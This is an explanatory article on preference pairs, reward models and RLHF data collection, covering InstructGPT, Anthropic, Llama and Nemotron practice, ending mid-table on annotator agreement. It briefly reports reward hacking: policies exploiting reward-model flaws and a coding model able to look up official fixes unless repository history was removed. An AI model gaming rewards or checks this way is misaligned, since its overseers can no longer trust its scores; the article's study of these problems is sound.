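# Preference pairs for training reward models, and how they relate to supervised fine-tuning in RLHF

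## The stages of RLHF and the data each stage uses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers apply it to a model that already writes fluent text, for example to make its answers more helpful or to reduce invented facts. The standard method has three stages, each with its own kind of data. Supervised fine-tuning uses example answers, reward model training uses comparisons between answers, and the last stage, reinforcement learning, needs only prompts.

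A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A base model is a language model trained only on this prediction task, using a very large text corpus. Given a question, it may produce three more questions, because lists of questions are common in such a corpus. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the subject, explains that the model has learned to "continue the pattern". The text that a user supplies is the prompt, and the text that the model writes after it is the response. Post-training is everything developers do to a base model to make its responses useful, including RLHF.

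InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its base model GPT-3, is the standard example of RLHF. It is small and old by the standards of 2026, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) gives the number of prompts used in every stage.

| Stage | What people supplied | Training prompts | Written by contractors | From OpenAI's customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
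| Supervised fine-tuning | A written answer to each prompt | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | A ranking of 4 to 9 model responses per prompt | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing beyond the prompt | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 |

### Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a model to reproduce example responses token by token. Each example, called a demonstration, is a response that someone wrote or selected for the model to imitate. When the examples answer instructions, SFT is also called instruction tuning.

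Take the prompt "Explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue." A demonstration for it might read:

> Sunlight looks white, but it is really lots of colours mixed together. When it comes down through the air, the blue part bounces around more than the other colours. So blue light reaches your eyes from all over the sky.

At each position in this text, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable. The prompt's tokens usually do not count towards the training signal, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, so the model learns to respond to prompts rather than to write them.

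For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test to write the demonstrations. The figure of 12,725 somewhat overstates the number of separate tasks, because contractors often wrote one instruction with several sample queries and answers, and the team made several training items from it by drawing different sets of samples. Training ran for 16 passes over the data. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, but people's ratings of its responses kept improving. The team therefore chose the final SFT checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training) by its score from a reward model, so even the supervised stage used preference data.

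### A reward model from comparisons

Demonstrations are slow to write, and someone has to be able to write a good one. Comparing is easier. For the next stage the developers sample several responses to the same prompt, mostly from the SFT model, and ask a person which is better. Suppose that the sky prompt yields these four, and that a labeller ranks them in this order, best first:

- A: "Sunlight has all the colours of the rainbow hiding in it. The air bounces the blue around the most, so you see blue wherever you look up."
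- B: "The sky is blue because air scatters blue light more than red light."
- C: "Rayleigh scattering intensity varies inversely with the fourth power of wavelength, so short wavelengths dominate diffuse skylight."
- D: "The sky is blue because it reflects the sea."

B is correct, though it leaves "scatters" unexplained. C is correct and useless to a six-year-old. D is easy to follow and false.

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. The labels apply only within each pair. B is rejected when paired with A but chosen when paired with C, and C can be chosen over D without being a good answer. When a language model judges the responses instead of a person, researchers call the labels AI feedback.

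A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The InstructGPT labellers ranked 4 to 9 responses for each of 33,207 prompts, so they must have produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. This fits Ouyang and colleagues' remark that the pairs outnumber the prompts by an order of magnitude.

The pairs train the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to predict which response people would prefer. It is usually a language model whose last layer is replaced with one that outputs a score. Training pushes the score of each chosen response above that of its rejected partner. It usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores, as with Elo ratings in chess. The zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and the InstructGPT team shifted the scores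 so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. The team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for a 175-billion-parameter language model, partly to save computing power and partly because training a larger reward model could be unstable.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In the last stage, a copy of the SFT model becomes the policy, which is the language model being trained. The policy writes a response to each prompt, and the reward model scores it. A reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. The 31,144 prompts have no human-written responses or rankings, so at this stage the policy learns about people's preferences only through the reward model.

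Relying on the reward model is also a weakness, because it only approximates human preferences. If it overrates any answer that mentions rainbows, the policy will learn by trial and error to mention them in every answer. Researchers call this over-optimisation when a rising score from the reward model no longer brings better responses, or brings worse ones.

The standard precaution is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, usually the SFT model. For each response, the penalty divides the probability the policy assigns to it by the probability the SFT model assigns to it, and subtracts an amount proportional to the logarithm of that ratio from the reward. A larger constant in front of the penalty keeps the policy closer to the SFT model. An SFT model seldom mentions rainbows in answers about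 tax returns, so a policy that does so habitually receives a lower reward. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few stock answers.

Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also made the model worse at some public language benchmarks. Mixing next-token training on the original corpus into the updates recovered much of the loss. In the final evaluation, labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85 ± 3% of comparisons, and even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. People who had produced none of the training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not just fit the original labellers' preferences. Developers can also repeat the reward-model and reinforcement-learning stages with new comparisons of the improved policy's responses, though most of InstructGPT's comparisons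 were of responses from SFT models.

### Origins

RLHF began with simulated robots and Atari games rather than language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents towards goals that people can recognise but may be unable to demonstrate or write down as a formula. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds per decision. A network fitted to their choices supplied the reward. The agents learned from this reward without a prior supervised stage, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach them new behaviours such as a backflip.

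*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to GPT-2, with labellers choosing the best of four texts. About 5,000 choices were enough to make the model's story continuations more cheerful or more vividly descriptive. Summarisation took 60,000 choices, but the resulting models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The labellers liked these summaries, perhaps because they took copying as a quick sign of accuracy. In each run the policy generated two million responses, far more than people would read, which is the practical reason for using a reward model.

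Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, also worked on summaries, but they started from a supervised model, collected 64,832 comparisons and kept much closer contact with the labellers. People preferred the output of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a purely supervised model ten times the size. For InstructGPT, OpenAI then extended this procedure from summarizing Reddit posts to the tasks its customers requested.

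### Where pair-trained reward models stand in 2025 and 2026

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, still treats the sequence of demonstrations, reward model and policy optimisation as the standard framework. Its "two-stage" label for RLHF covers only the reward model and policy optimisation. The main alternative in the review is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

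Preference pairs are now used alongside another source of reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the outcome, such as whether a maths answer matches the known one or whether code passes its tests. According to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), training on tasks with verifiable or rubric-based rewards has become a standard stage of post-training.

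In NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model on 82,000 preference pairs and ran RLHF straight after SFT. Later stages trained the model on maths with rule-based checks and on competitive programming by running the code. The team kept maths and competitive-programming prompts out of RLHF because a reward model's scores may be less reliable there than a checker's. In early experiments, including the maths prompts lowered the score on AIME 2025, a benchmark of competition problems, by 2%. RLHF still improved results in maths and code, which the team attributes to less rambling and repetition. The team also dropped the KL penalty, so that part of the 2022 recipe is no longer universal.

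The order of the stages also varies. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the primary stage uses verifiable rewards, followed by software engineering and then RLHF to improve instruction following and the general quality of interaction. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), training with verifiable rewards and RLHF run together after SFT, and each sample goes to a verifier or a reward model depending on the task. In that project, a competitive-programming solution earns 1 if it gets full credit on the tests and 0 otherwise, while in one branch a second language model verifies the answers to maths and science questions. Automatic checks can also have loopholes. For the software-engineering tasks in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA had to delete the later history of each code repository so that the model could not look up the official fix.

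Some newer pipelines use a generative reward model, which writes an analysis of the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then scores each response and ranks the pair. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which such models generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and so reduce the risk of reward hacking, where the policy exploits the reward model's flaws. NVIDIA still trained its model on preference pairs, drawn from the HelpSteer3 preference dataset, a subset of human votes from a public chatbot arena and a synthetic safety dataset. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a generative reward model compares every pair of responses that the policy samples for a prompt.

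For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA built a larger generative reward model on top of the SFT model because bigger policies were increasingly exploiting smaller reward models. According to the company, reasoning reward models had reduced the problem, but substantial failures remained. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), a report on a model for local use, reuses the Ultra reward model in its own RLHF stage. Generative reward models are also used in supervised fine-tuning. For part of Ultra's chat data, NVIDIA sampled several responses from another developer's model, GLM-5, and kept the one that a generative reward model rated highest, whereas in 2022 a contractor would have written the demonstration.

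So much of this comes from one company that it may not represent the whole field. An independent example is *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe whose developers used the openly available Skywork reward model instead of training their own. They preferred this to DPO because it applies the reward to on-policy data, which are responses generated by the model being trained, rather than to off-policy data, which come from other models or from people. Their RLHF training also used prompts from HH-RLHF, a well-known preference dataset, but not its chosen and rejected responses, which they used in a side analysis.

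For open-ended tasks, rubrics are a newer alternative to the pair-trained reward model. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how developers split the quality of a response into explicit criteria, have a language model judge each one, and combine the marks into the reward. For the sky prompt, the criteria might be that the explanation is true, uses no word a six-year-old would not know, and stays under four sentences. A rubric needs no preference pairs, but the reward then depends heavily on how well the judging model applies it.

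## Choosing prompts and sampling the responses to be compared

Before labellers can compare responses, a team has to choose prompts and generate competing responses to them. Both steps limit what the reward model can learn. If the prompts include no requests for poems, the labellers never compare poems, and if two responses are nearly identical, a choice between them carries almost no information.

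### Where the prompts come from

A model's existing users are the obvious source of prompts, but customers rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3, so contractors wrote the first prompts for InstructGPT. Some prompts were for any task the contractor could think of, some combined an instruction with several worked examples, and some were based on uses that customers had described when they applied for access. OpenAI trained a first model on demonstrations for these prompts and released it in beta in early 2021. Ouyang and colleagues could then use prompts that customers typed into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out models. OpenAI notified customers there that it might train on their prompts.

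Prompts from real users are repetitive. A customer testing a template may send it hundreds of times with only the last line changed. The team removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, kept no more than about 200 from any one user, and filtered personal information out of the training set. It also split the data into training and test sets by user instead of by prompt, so that the test score would reflect how the model does with new customers. A random split could put a shop's request for a lawnmower advert in the training set and its request for a hedge trimmer advert in the test set, and the score would then partly reflect familiarity with that shop.

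Contractors also sorted the reward-model prompts by use. Open-ended writing made up 45.6% of them and summarisation 4.2%. Over 96% of the whole dataset was in English, so the comparisons contained little evidence about what people prefer in other languages.

Other developers have labellers write prompts as they go. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked one of two responses at every turn. The conversation continued from the response they picked, so each choice shaped the next prompt. In sessions where crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful behaviour, the team had asked them to pick the more harmful response, so the conversations got steadily worse. Beyond the first turn, the model could not learn from the data what a sophisticated reply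 to a harmful request looks like. The team advised others to have people pick the better response instead. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators also wrote each prompt before comparing two responses to it.

Prompts can also come from existing text. Stiennon and colleagues used 123,169 Reddit posts, after filtering, as prompts for their summarisation project. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) took most of its prompts from public preference datasets such as HH-RLHF and added a small number of real user queries. Prompts can also be synthetic. Anthropic generated 369,000 by showing a language model about ten good human queries at a time and having it write similar ones. The policy learned about as efficiently from these as from the crowdworkers' own prompts, though the team used the synthetic prompts for reinforcement learning and not for comparisons.

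Some prompts are too easy to be worth a labeller's time. Hu, Li and colleagues filtered these out in *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling* (2024). They had their SFT model and GPT-4 answer each prompt, scored both answers with an existing reward model, and kept the prompt only if GPT-4's answer scored higher by more than a set margin. This removed around 10% of the prompts. Meta's team, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), made the prompts more complex after each round of training to target areas where the model lagged.

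Outsiders do not know where the prompts for many recent models came from. The survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found no further information on prompt selection in Anthropic's publications after the 2022 paper.

### Why supervised fine-tuning usually comes first

A base model is a poor source of responses to compare because it tends to continue a prompt instead of answering it. For the sky prompt, it might write "Explain to a six-year-old why grass is green" in one sample and the opening of a parenting blog in another. A labeller can pick one of these, but the choice gives little information about what makes a good explanation. A reward model trained on comparisons between non-answers would later have to score real answers from the policy. An SFT model usually attempts the task, so the labeller can judge accuracy, clarity and tone.

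In the InstructGPT evaluations, contractors found that GPT-3 failed to follow the instruction more often than the models trained on feedback did. Most of the comparisons came from the SFT models, but Ouyang and colleagues also sampled some responses from policies they had already trained with PPO.

Anthropic used context distillation instead of SFT on demonstrations to get a model that answers prompts. This method trains a model to behave as it would if every prompt began with sample conversations featuring a helpful assistant. Bai and colleagues consider it much closer to prompting than to a supervised stage, and their crowdworkers could still hold useful conversations with the resulting model.

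Llama 2's SFT model soon produced responses good enough to be worth comparing with each other. Meta's team checked 180 examples by hand and found that the model's responses were often competitive with those the annotators had written. The team stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540 and moved more of the annotation effort to preference pairs.

### Getting responses that differ

Software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different responses. The temperature, $T$, controls how much they vary. The model gives each possible next token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

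$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that at temperature $T = 1$ the model is four times as likely to begin with "Sunlight" as with "Air". At $T = 0.5$ it is sixteen times as likely, and at $T = 2$ only twice as likely. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token, so repeated samples are nearly identical. Very high temperatures add variety but also produce a lot of nonsense. As a rule of thumb, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends sampling four to eight responses per prompt from several models, at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0.

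Ranking many responses to each prompt, as labellers did for InstructGPT, produces pairs quickly, but the pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight of the 36 pairs. A labeller who reads nine responses to one prompt could instead read two responses to each of four prompts. For Llama 2, Meta chose two responses per prompt, mainly to make the set of prompts as diverse as possible.

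Using more than one model makes the responses differ in ways that temperature alone may not. The responses in each Llama 2 pair came from two model variants, and the team also varied the temperature. For Llama 3, the models could differ in their training data and methods, so one might be stronger at code than the other. In the 2025 study of policy discriminators, prompts from public datasets already had two responses. To reduce possible bias in these pairs, the researchers added a third response from a model picked at random from GPT-4o, OpenAI o1, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.

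Stiennon and colleagues took summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, the human-written references, and various baselines. They trained the first reward model on about 10,800 comparisons. Half were between two summaries from the same supervised model, and half were between one of that model's summaries and a reference. In the data for the final reward model, about 44% of comparisons included a reference summary and about 23% included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

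Some of the other summaries came from best-of-N sampling. The team drew N summaries from a supervised model at temperature 0.7, with N as high as 512, and kept the one with the highest reward-model score. This yields better samples than the model usually writes, without further training. The team had no systematic plan for which policies to sample and thought a simpler approach would probably have worked too, so the proportions shouldn't be treated as a recipe.

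The choice of sources also affects which responses the reward model can judge. Anthropic's reward model was trained only on model-written responses. In one test, Anthropic researchers wrote a fluent account of US presidential elections with subtle errors, and the reward model scored it much higher than an honest "I don't know". Bai and colleagues suggest that this may have happened because the account was written by people rather than a model. Another possible cause is that their crowdworkers did little fact-checking and often preferred responses with broken links.

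### Pairs that are too easy or too close

In standard reward-model training, the size of the update from a pair is proportional to the probability the model gives to the rejected response winning. If the model already gives the chosen response a 98% chance, the update is one twenty-fifth of what it would be at 50%. Comparing a sensible answer with gibberish therefore teaches the model very little after the early stages of training. A pair can also be too close. If labellers split almost evenly between two good explanations of why the sky is blue, their labels push the scores in opposite directions, and the updates mostly cancel out.

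Meta's annotators recorded how strongly they preferred the chosen response. The Llama 2 helpfulness reward model scored the chosen response higher in 80.7% of pairs marked "significantly better". This fell to 67.5% for "better", 60.9% for "slightly better" and 54.7% for "negligibly better" or unsure, compared with 50% for random guessing. The share of these near-ties rose as Llama 2-Chat improved. A better policy writes fewer obviously bad responses, so its pairs become harder to label.

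Hu and colleagues tried to remove both kinds of unhelpful pair before paying people to label them. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5, and the team discarded pairs with equal scores or extreme gaps, such as 5 against 1, which removed nearly 60% of the pairs. Annotators then reviewed the rest, and the team dropped nearly half of those, leaving about 20% of the original pairs.

Reward models trained on the 30,000 or so pairs that survived human review averaged 68.3% or 71.4% on four public benchmarks, depending on model size. Those trained on about 54,000 pairs from before the review averaged 67.5% or 70.4%. Both sets had already been through the difficulty filter, so the small improvement supports the human review but does not show that discarding easy pairs makes a better reward model.

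There are reasons to doubt that filtering pairs improves the reward model. Meta's team argued that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the final model, and a reward model trained on few blatant failures may not penalise them reliably. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still better to include than to leave out. The stronger argument for filtering at this stage is that it saves people's time for pairs whose outcome is not already obvious.

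### On-policy pairs and why they age

In reinforcement learning, on-policy data strictly means data that the latest version of the policy has produced for its own next update. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that people use the term more loosely for preference data, to mean that the responses come from the current family of models, such as the SFT checkpoint about to go through RLHF. A pair can still count as on-policy when it is a few weeks and several checkpoints old.

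Off-policy pairs are easier to get, and the survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes them as more diverse. One of its examples is SHP, a public dataset of 385,000 preferences between human-written responses.

The case for on-policy pairs is that the reward model needs to be accurate about the responses it will score. In a hypothetical example, the SFT model often claims in March that the sky reflects the sea. Labellers reject those answers, the reward model learns to score them low, and reinforcement learning gets rid of them. By May nearly every answer is true, but many now open with a paragraph praising the question. The March pairs contain few such openings, so the reward model has little basis for scoring them. The March labels are still correct, but they mainly teach the reward model to penalise an error that the policy now rarely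 makes.

Demonstrations do not become outdated in this way. SFT starts from a base model, which has no policy of its own for the data to match, and its loss function does not compare the example text with anything the model wrote. Lambert points out that neither the starting point nor the loss function requires on-policy data. A demonstration can still become outdated if standards rise, but training another model does not in itself make it less relevant.

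It is less clear how closely the pairs have to match the policy. Lambert himself notes that the need for on-policy data is not well documented. Hu and colleagues recommend that at least the chosen response come from a model no weaker than the policy, such as a 65-billion-parameter model for a 13-billion-parameter policy, which may mean using another model's outputs. Almost all of Anthropic's pairs came from 52-billion-parameter models, yet reward models trained on them still improved policies less than a fiftieth of that size. Meta kept public preference datasets in the Llama 2 mixture because it saw no harm from them and thought they might make the reward model harder to exploit. A later section covers experiments that measure how a mismatch affects the final policy.

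### Repeated collection at Anthropic and Meta

If preference pairs become less useful as the policy improves, developers can collect new ones from the improved policy. Anthropic did this in three phases in 2022. Crowdworkers first compared responses from the context-distilled model. They then compared responses selected by rejection sampling, in which a reward model trained on the earlier pairs chose the best of several candidates, usually 16. In the final phase, they compared responses from RLHF policies, which the team updated roughly once a week for about five weeks. For each update, the team combined the new comparisons with the old ones, trained new reward models on them, and used those models to train new policies for the crowdworkers to talk to.

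| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmfulness comparisons | Accuracy of the final reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Weekly RLHF policies | 22,000 | 0 | 67% |

The last column gives accuracy on comparisons held out from each phase. The final reward model had trained on data from all three phases, so outdated training data cannot fully explain the decline. Bai and colleagues attribute it to better responses being harder to tell apart.

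One drawback of repeated collection is that RLHF narrows the range of responses a policy gives, which reduces variety in the next batch. The team partly offset this by giving crowdworkers several snapshots at once, taken from different points in training and different weeks.

To check that the benefit did not come only from having more data, Anthropic trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from the first phase and another on an even mixture of about 15,000 from each phase. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This is good evidence for the whole procedure, but it does not isolate the effect of freshness, because the later responses were also better and more varied, and the team suspected that its crowdworkers had improved during the project.

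Meta collected about 1.4 million preference pairs for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches. It used the growing dataset to train better reward models and five successive RLHF versions of the chat model. The team warned that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade when the policy's responses change, so it thought it important to collect new pairs from the latest version before each new round of tuning. It held out 1,000 examples from each batch for testing.

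Meta ran six rounds of post-training for Llama 3, each with new preference annotations and new SFT data. It trained the reward model on all the pairs collected so far, but used only the latest batches for DPO. Old pairs can still help a reward model learn general distinctions, but DPO trains the policy directly on the responses in each pair, so it matters more that those responses are close to what the policy currently writes.

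### Collection in 2025 and 2026

Many teams that buy human preferences still work in batches. In the 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries. In a smaller contract of around $500,000, the early batches go largely toward calibration, and the team discards more of them because of quality problems. The team aims to see the data improving the model by week four or five. Vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, so a team whose latest policy is not ready may have to keep collecting comparisons from a model it has little confidence in. Data that does not fit into the training pipeline right away often goes stale.

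*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production system for engaging, steerable chat models. At each iteration, its developers add a new batch of preferences and train a new reward model on the enlarged dataset. They found that new batches did not significantly improve accuracy on earlier ones, and concluded that each batch captures fairly distinct preferences. The same result would appear if the reward model had already learned all it could from the earlier batches. New data also did not make the model forget old preferences, which the developers attribute to keeping the annotation guidelines nearly constant.

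*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) updates the reward model with new pairs, each comparing a response from the updated policy with one from its predecessor. It combines these with older pairs that the original reward model labelled. The policy did worse with either kind alone, which suggests that adding fresh comparisons to older data works better than replacing it.

Preference pairs can also be chosen without sampling from a particular policy. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) pooled existing pairs from more than 40 public sources. It still worked in rounds, but each round searched the pool for pairs resembling those that the current reward model got wrong or scored with low confidence, instead of sampling new responses. The new training data in each round therefore depended on the reward model's weaknesses, whichever model had written the responses.

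## How human annotators compare responses

After sampling the responses, a team asks annotators which ones they prefer. The annotators usually also record details such as ratings, their reasons and how strong the preference is. The team discards most of this detail when it converts the annotations into pairs of chosen and rejected responses.

### One labelling task

An InstructGPT labeller first saw the user's instruction next to a single response. They rated the response from 1 (worst) to 7 (best), then answered yes/no questions about it, including whether it failed to follow the instruction, would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant, contained violent content, denigrated a protected class or gave harmful advice. OpenAI told labellers to skip a task if the user's intention was very unclear, and generally also if they lacked the expertise to judge it.

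After going through the responses one by one, the labeller saw them all together and sorted them from best to worst. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged labellers to give two responses the same rank if they seemed about equally good. For the sky prompt, a labeller might rate responses A to D at 7, 5, 2 and 2, and still rank C above D because C is at least true.

The team trained the reward model only on the rankings, leaving out ties. It used the ratings and yes/no answers to help evaluate the models, for example on how often they ignored an explicit constraint. At one point labellers also marked whether a response was "potentially harmful", but the team dropped this question because labellers had to guess too much about how customers would use the text.

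### Instructions and the order of criteria

Criteria can conflict, so annotators need to know which comes first. While collecting the training data, OpenAI asked labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, and the reward model learned those priorities. When labellers evaluated the finished policy, they were asked to put truthfulness and harmlessness first instead. Putting harmlessness first during training would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and the team worried that it might then refuse innocent ones too.

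The evaluation instructions allowed exceptions. A labeller could favour the more helpful response if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about something high-stakes such as medical or legal advice. For borderline cases, labellers were to ask themselves which response they would rather get from a customer assistant.

Instructions to labellers can affect the model in unintended ways. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedges like this partly because they told labellers to reward humility about what is known.

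For their summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. They gave no fixed rule for weighing these against each other, and expected labellers to learn how through practice and feedback. Labellers also had to write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post, because someone who already knows the story may not notice that a summary is ambiguous.

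For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, an openly released NVIDIA dataset, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) set a stricter order of priority: instruction following, correctness, formatting, then clarity. They also defined each strength of preference. "Slightly better" is only for responses that do equally well on instructions and correctness, and if everything else is tied, the annotator should choose the shorter one. "Much better" applies when only one response is correct. Under these rules, B beats D by the largest margin, no matter how charming D's wording is.

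At Anthropic, by contrast, Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, beyond telling them that lying isn't helpful. They hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more closely checked one.

### Rankings, degrees of preference and ratings

In a ranking of $K$ responses, each response can be paired with $K-1$ others. Adding these up counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

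$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

Ranking four responses gives 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 pairs, and ranking nine gives 9 × 8 / 2 = 36. Each tie between two responses removes a pair, so if a labeller ranks A and B equally, the sky prompt yields five pairs instead of six.

The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses carry less information than 36 separate judgements would, because about 19 well-chosen yes/no answers are enough to identify one of the 362,880 possible orders. A ranking also forces the pairs to be consistent. Someone judging pairs one at a time might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which a ranking cannot express. A single mistake can also affect several pairs. If a labeller ranking four responses carelessly puts D first instead of last, three of the six pairs are wrong. The overlap between pairs also affects how the reward model has to be trained.

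Many teams show annotators just two responses and ask how strongly they prefer one. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* describes a 5-point scale with a tie in the middle and an 8-point scale, used in Anthropic's work, with four points on each side and no tie. NVIDIA also left out the tie for HelpSteer2-Preference, to make annotators choose a side and look harder for small differences.

| What the annotator records | Example | What is lost when only "chosen" and "rejected" remain |
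|---|---|---|
| A ranking of 4 to 9 responses, ties allowed | Ouyang and colleagues | Ties, and how far apart the ranks are |
| Confidence on a 9-point scale | Stiennon and colleagues | How confident the labeller was |
| A 5-point scale with a tie | Lambert | Ties, and whether the preference was strong |
| An 8-point scale without a tie | Bai and colleagues | Strength, and the weakest preferences, which the team discarded |
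| Six degrees of preference, or "neither response is valid" | Wang and colleagues | Strength, unless the training method uses it |
| A separate rating for each response | HelpSteer2's 5-point ratings | How good each response is, and any pair with equal ratings |

Even when annotators cannot choose a tie, some developers discard near-ties afterward. Anthropic discarded every comparison at the weakest level of preference and gave the rest equal weight. NVIDIA averaged several annotators' choices and discarded pairs whose average rounded to zero. Forcing a choice is still useful in NVIDIA's design, because three annotators who slightly prefer the same response produce a label, while three ties would not.

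Ratings can show that both responses are poor, which a preference pair cannot, but they are worse at separating responses of similar quality. The HelpSteer2 annotators rated each response for helpfulness before choosing between them. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. The two measures otherwise matched closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between preference and the difference in helpfulness scores.

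Ratings also depend on how each annotator uses the scale. One person's 3 may be another's 4, even if they agree that A is better than B. Developers can convert ratings to pairs by marking the highest-scored response as chosen and a randomly selected lower-scored one as rejected. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that pairs derived from score differences worked comparatively poorly for training Bradley-Terry models. They suspect that people rating responses one at a time have different expectations from people comparing them.

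### Conversations with several turns

Anthropic's conversations continued from whichever reply the crowdworker chose. Suppose a parent asks why the sky is blue, picks reply A and follows up with "So why is it orange at sunset?" The model then writes two new replies, which must both fit with A. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Each became a training example whose prompt was the whole conversation up to that point.

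The conversation doesn't continue from the rejected reply, so when people always pick the better reply, the data contain few examples of how a model should recover from a bad one. Bai and colleagues' reward models were somewhat more accurate on the first exchange than on later ones, but their accuracy stayed nearly constant after that.

Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with asking whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the replies. Someone who has just voiced an opinion may favour the reply that agrees with it. But having someone else judge is awkward in a live conversation, since the writer would have to wait for the verdict before continuing.

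A team can avoid the live conversation by collecting a preference only on the last turn, as NVIDIA did in both of its HelpSteer preference datasets. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started from real user conversations but replaced the assistant's earlier turns with text from other models to keep ChatGPT's writing out of the dataset. The user's next message was a reply to the original text, so it sometimes doesn't fit the replacement well. The team checked about a hundred of these conversations and found such mismatches rare.

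### Who the annotators are

To screen labellers for InstructGPT, OpenAI asked candidates to flag sensitive text, rank responses, write answers to sensitive prompts, and say which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about. It looked for roughly 75% agreement with its researchers on the flagging and ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the written answers. Of the 19 labellers who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Ouyang and colleagues say the model reflects the preferences of these labellers and of the researchers who instructed them, not human values in general.

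Stiennon and colleagues gave new labellers paid training, which included some comparisons where the researchers immediately explained their own choices. They kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. They then drew 10–20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool to see whose judgements were diverging. To check whether standards were shifting over time, they also included comparisons between a supervised model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. The win rate stayed about the same.

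Anthropic selected annotators by how well they wrote, on the theory that good writers who have interesting conversations are also good judges. It recruited US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and added freelancers from Upwork. About 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data, so a dataset with well over 100,000 comparisons can represent the tastes of very few people.

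### How often annotators agree

The agreement rate is the share of pairs for which two annotators choose the same response. Two annotators choosing at random would agree half the time.

| Project | People compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Training labellers with each other | 72.6 ± 1.5% |
| InstructGPT | Held-out labellers with each other | 77.3 ± 1.3% |
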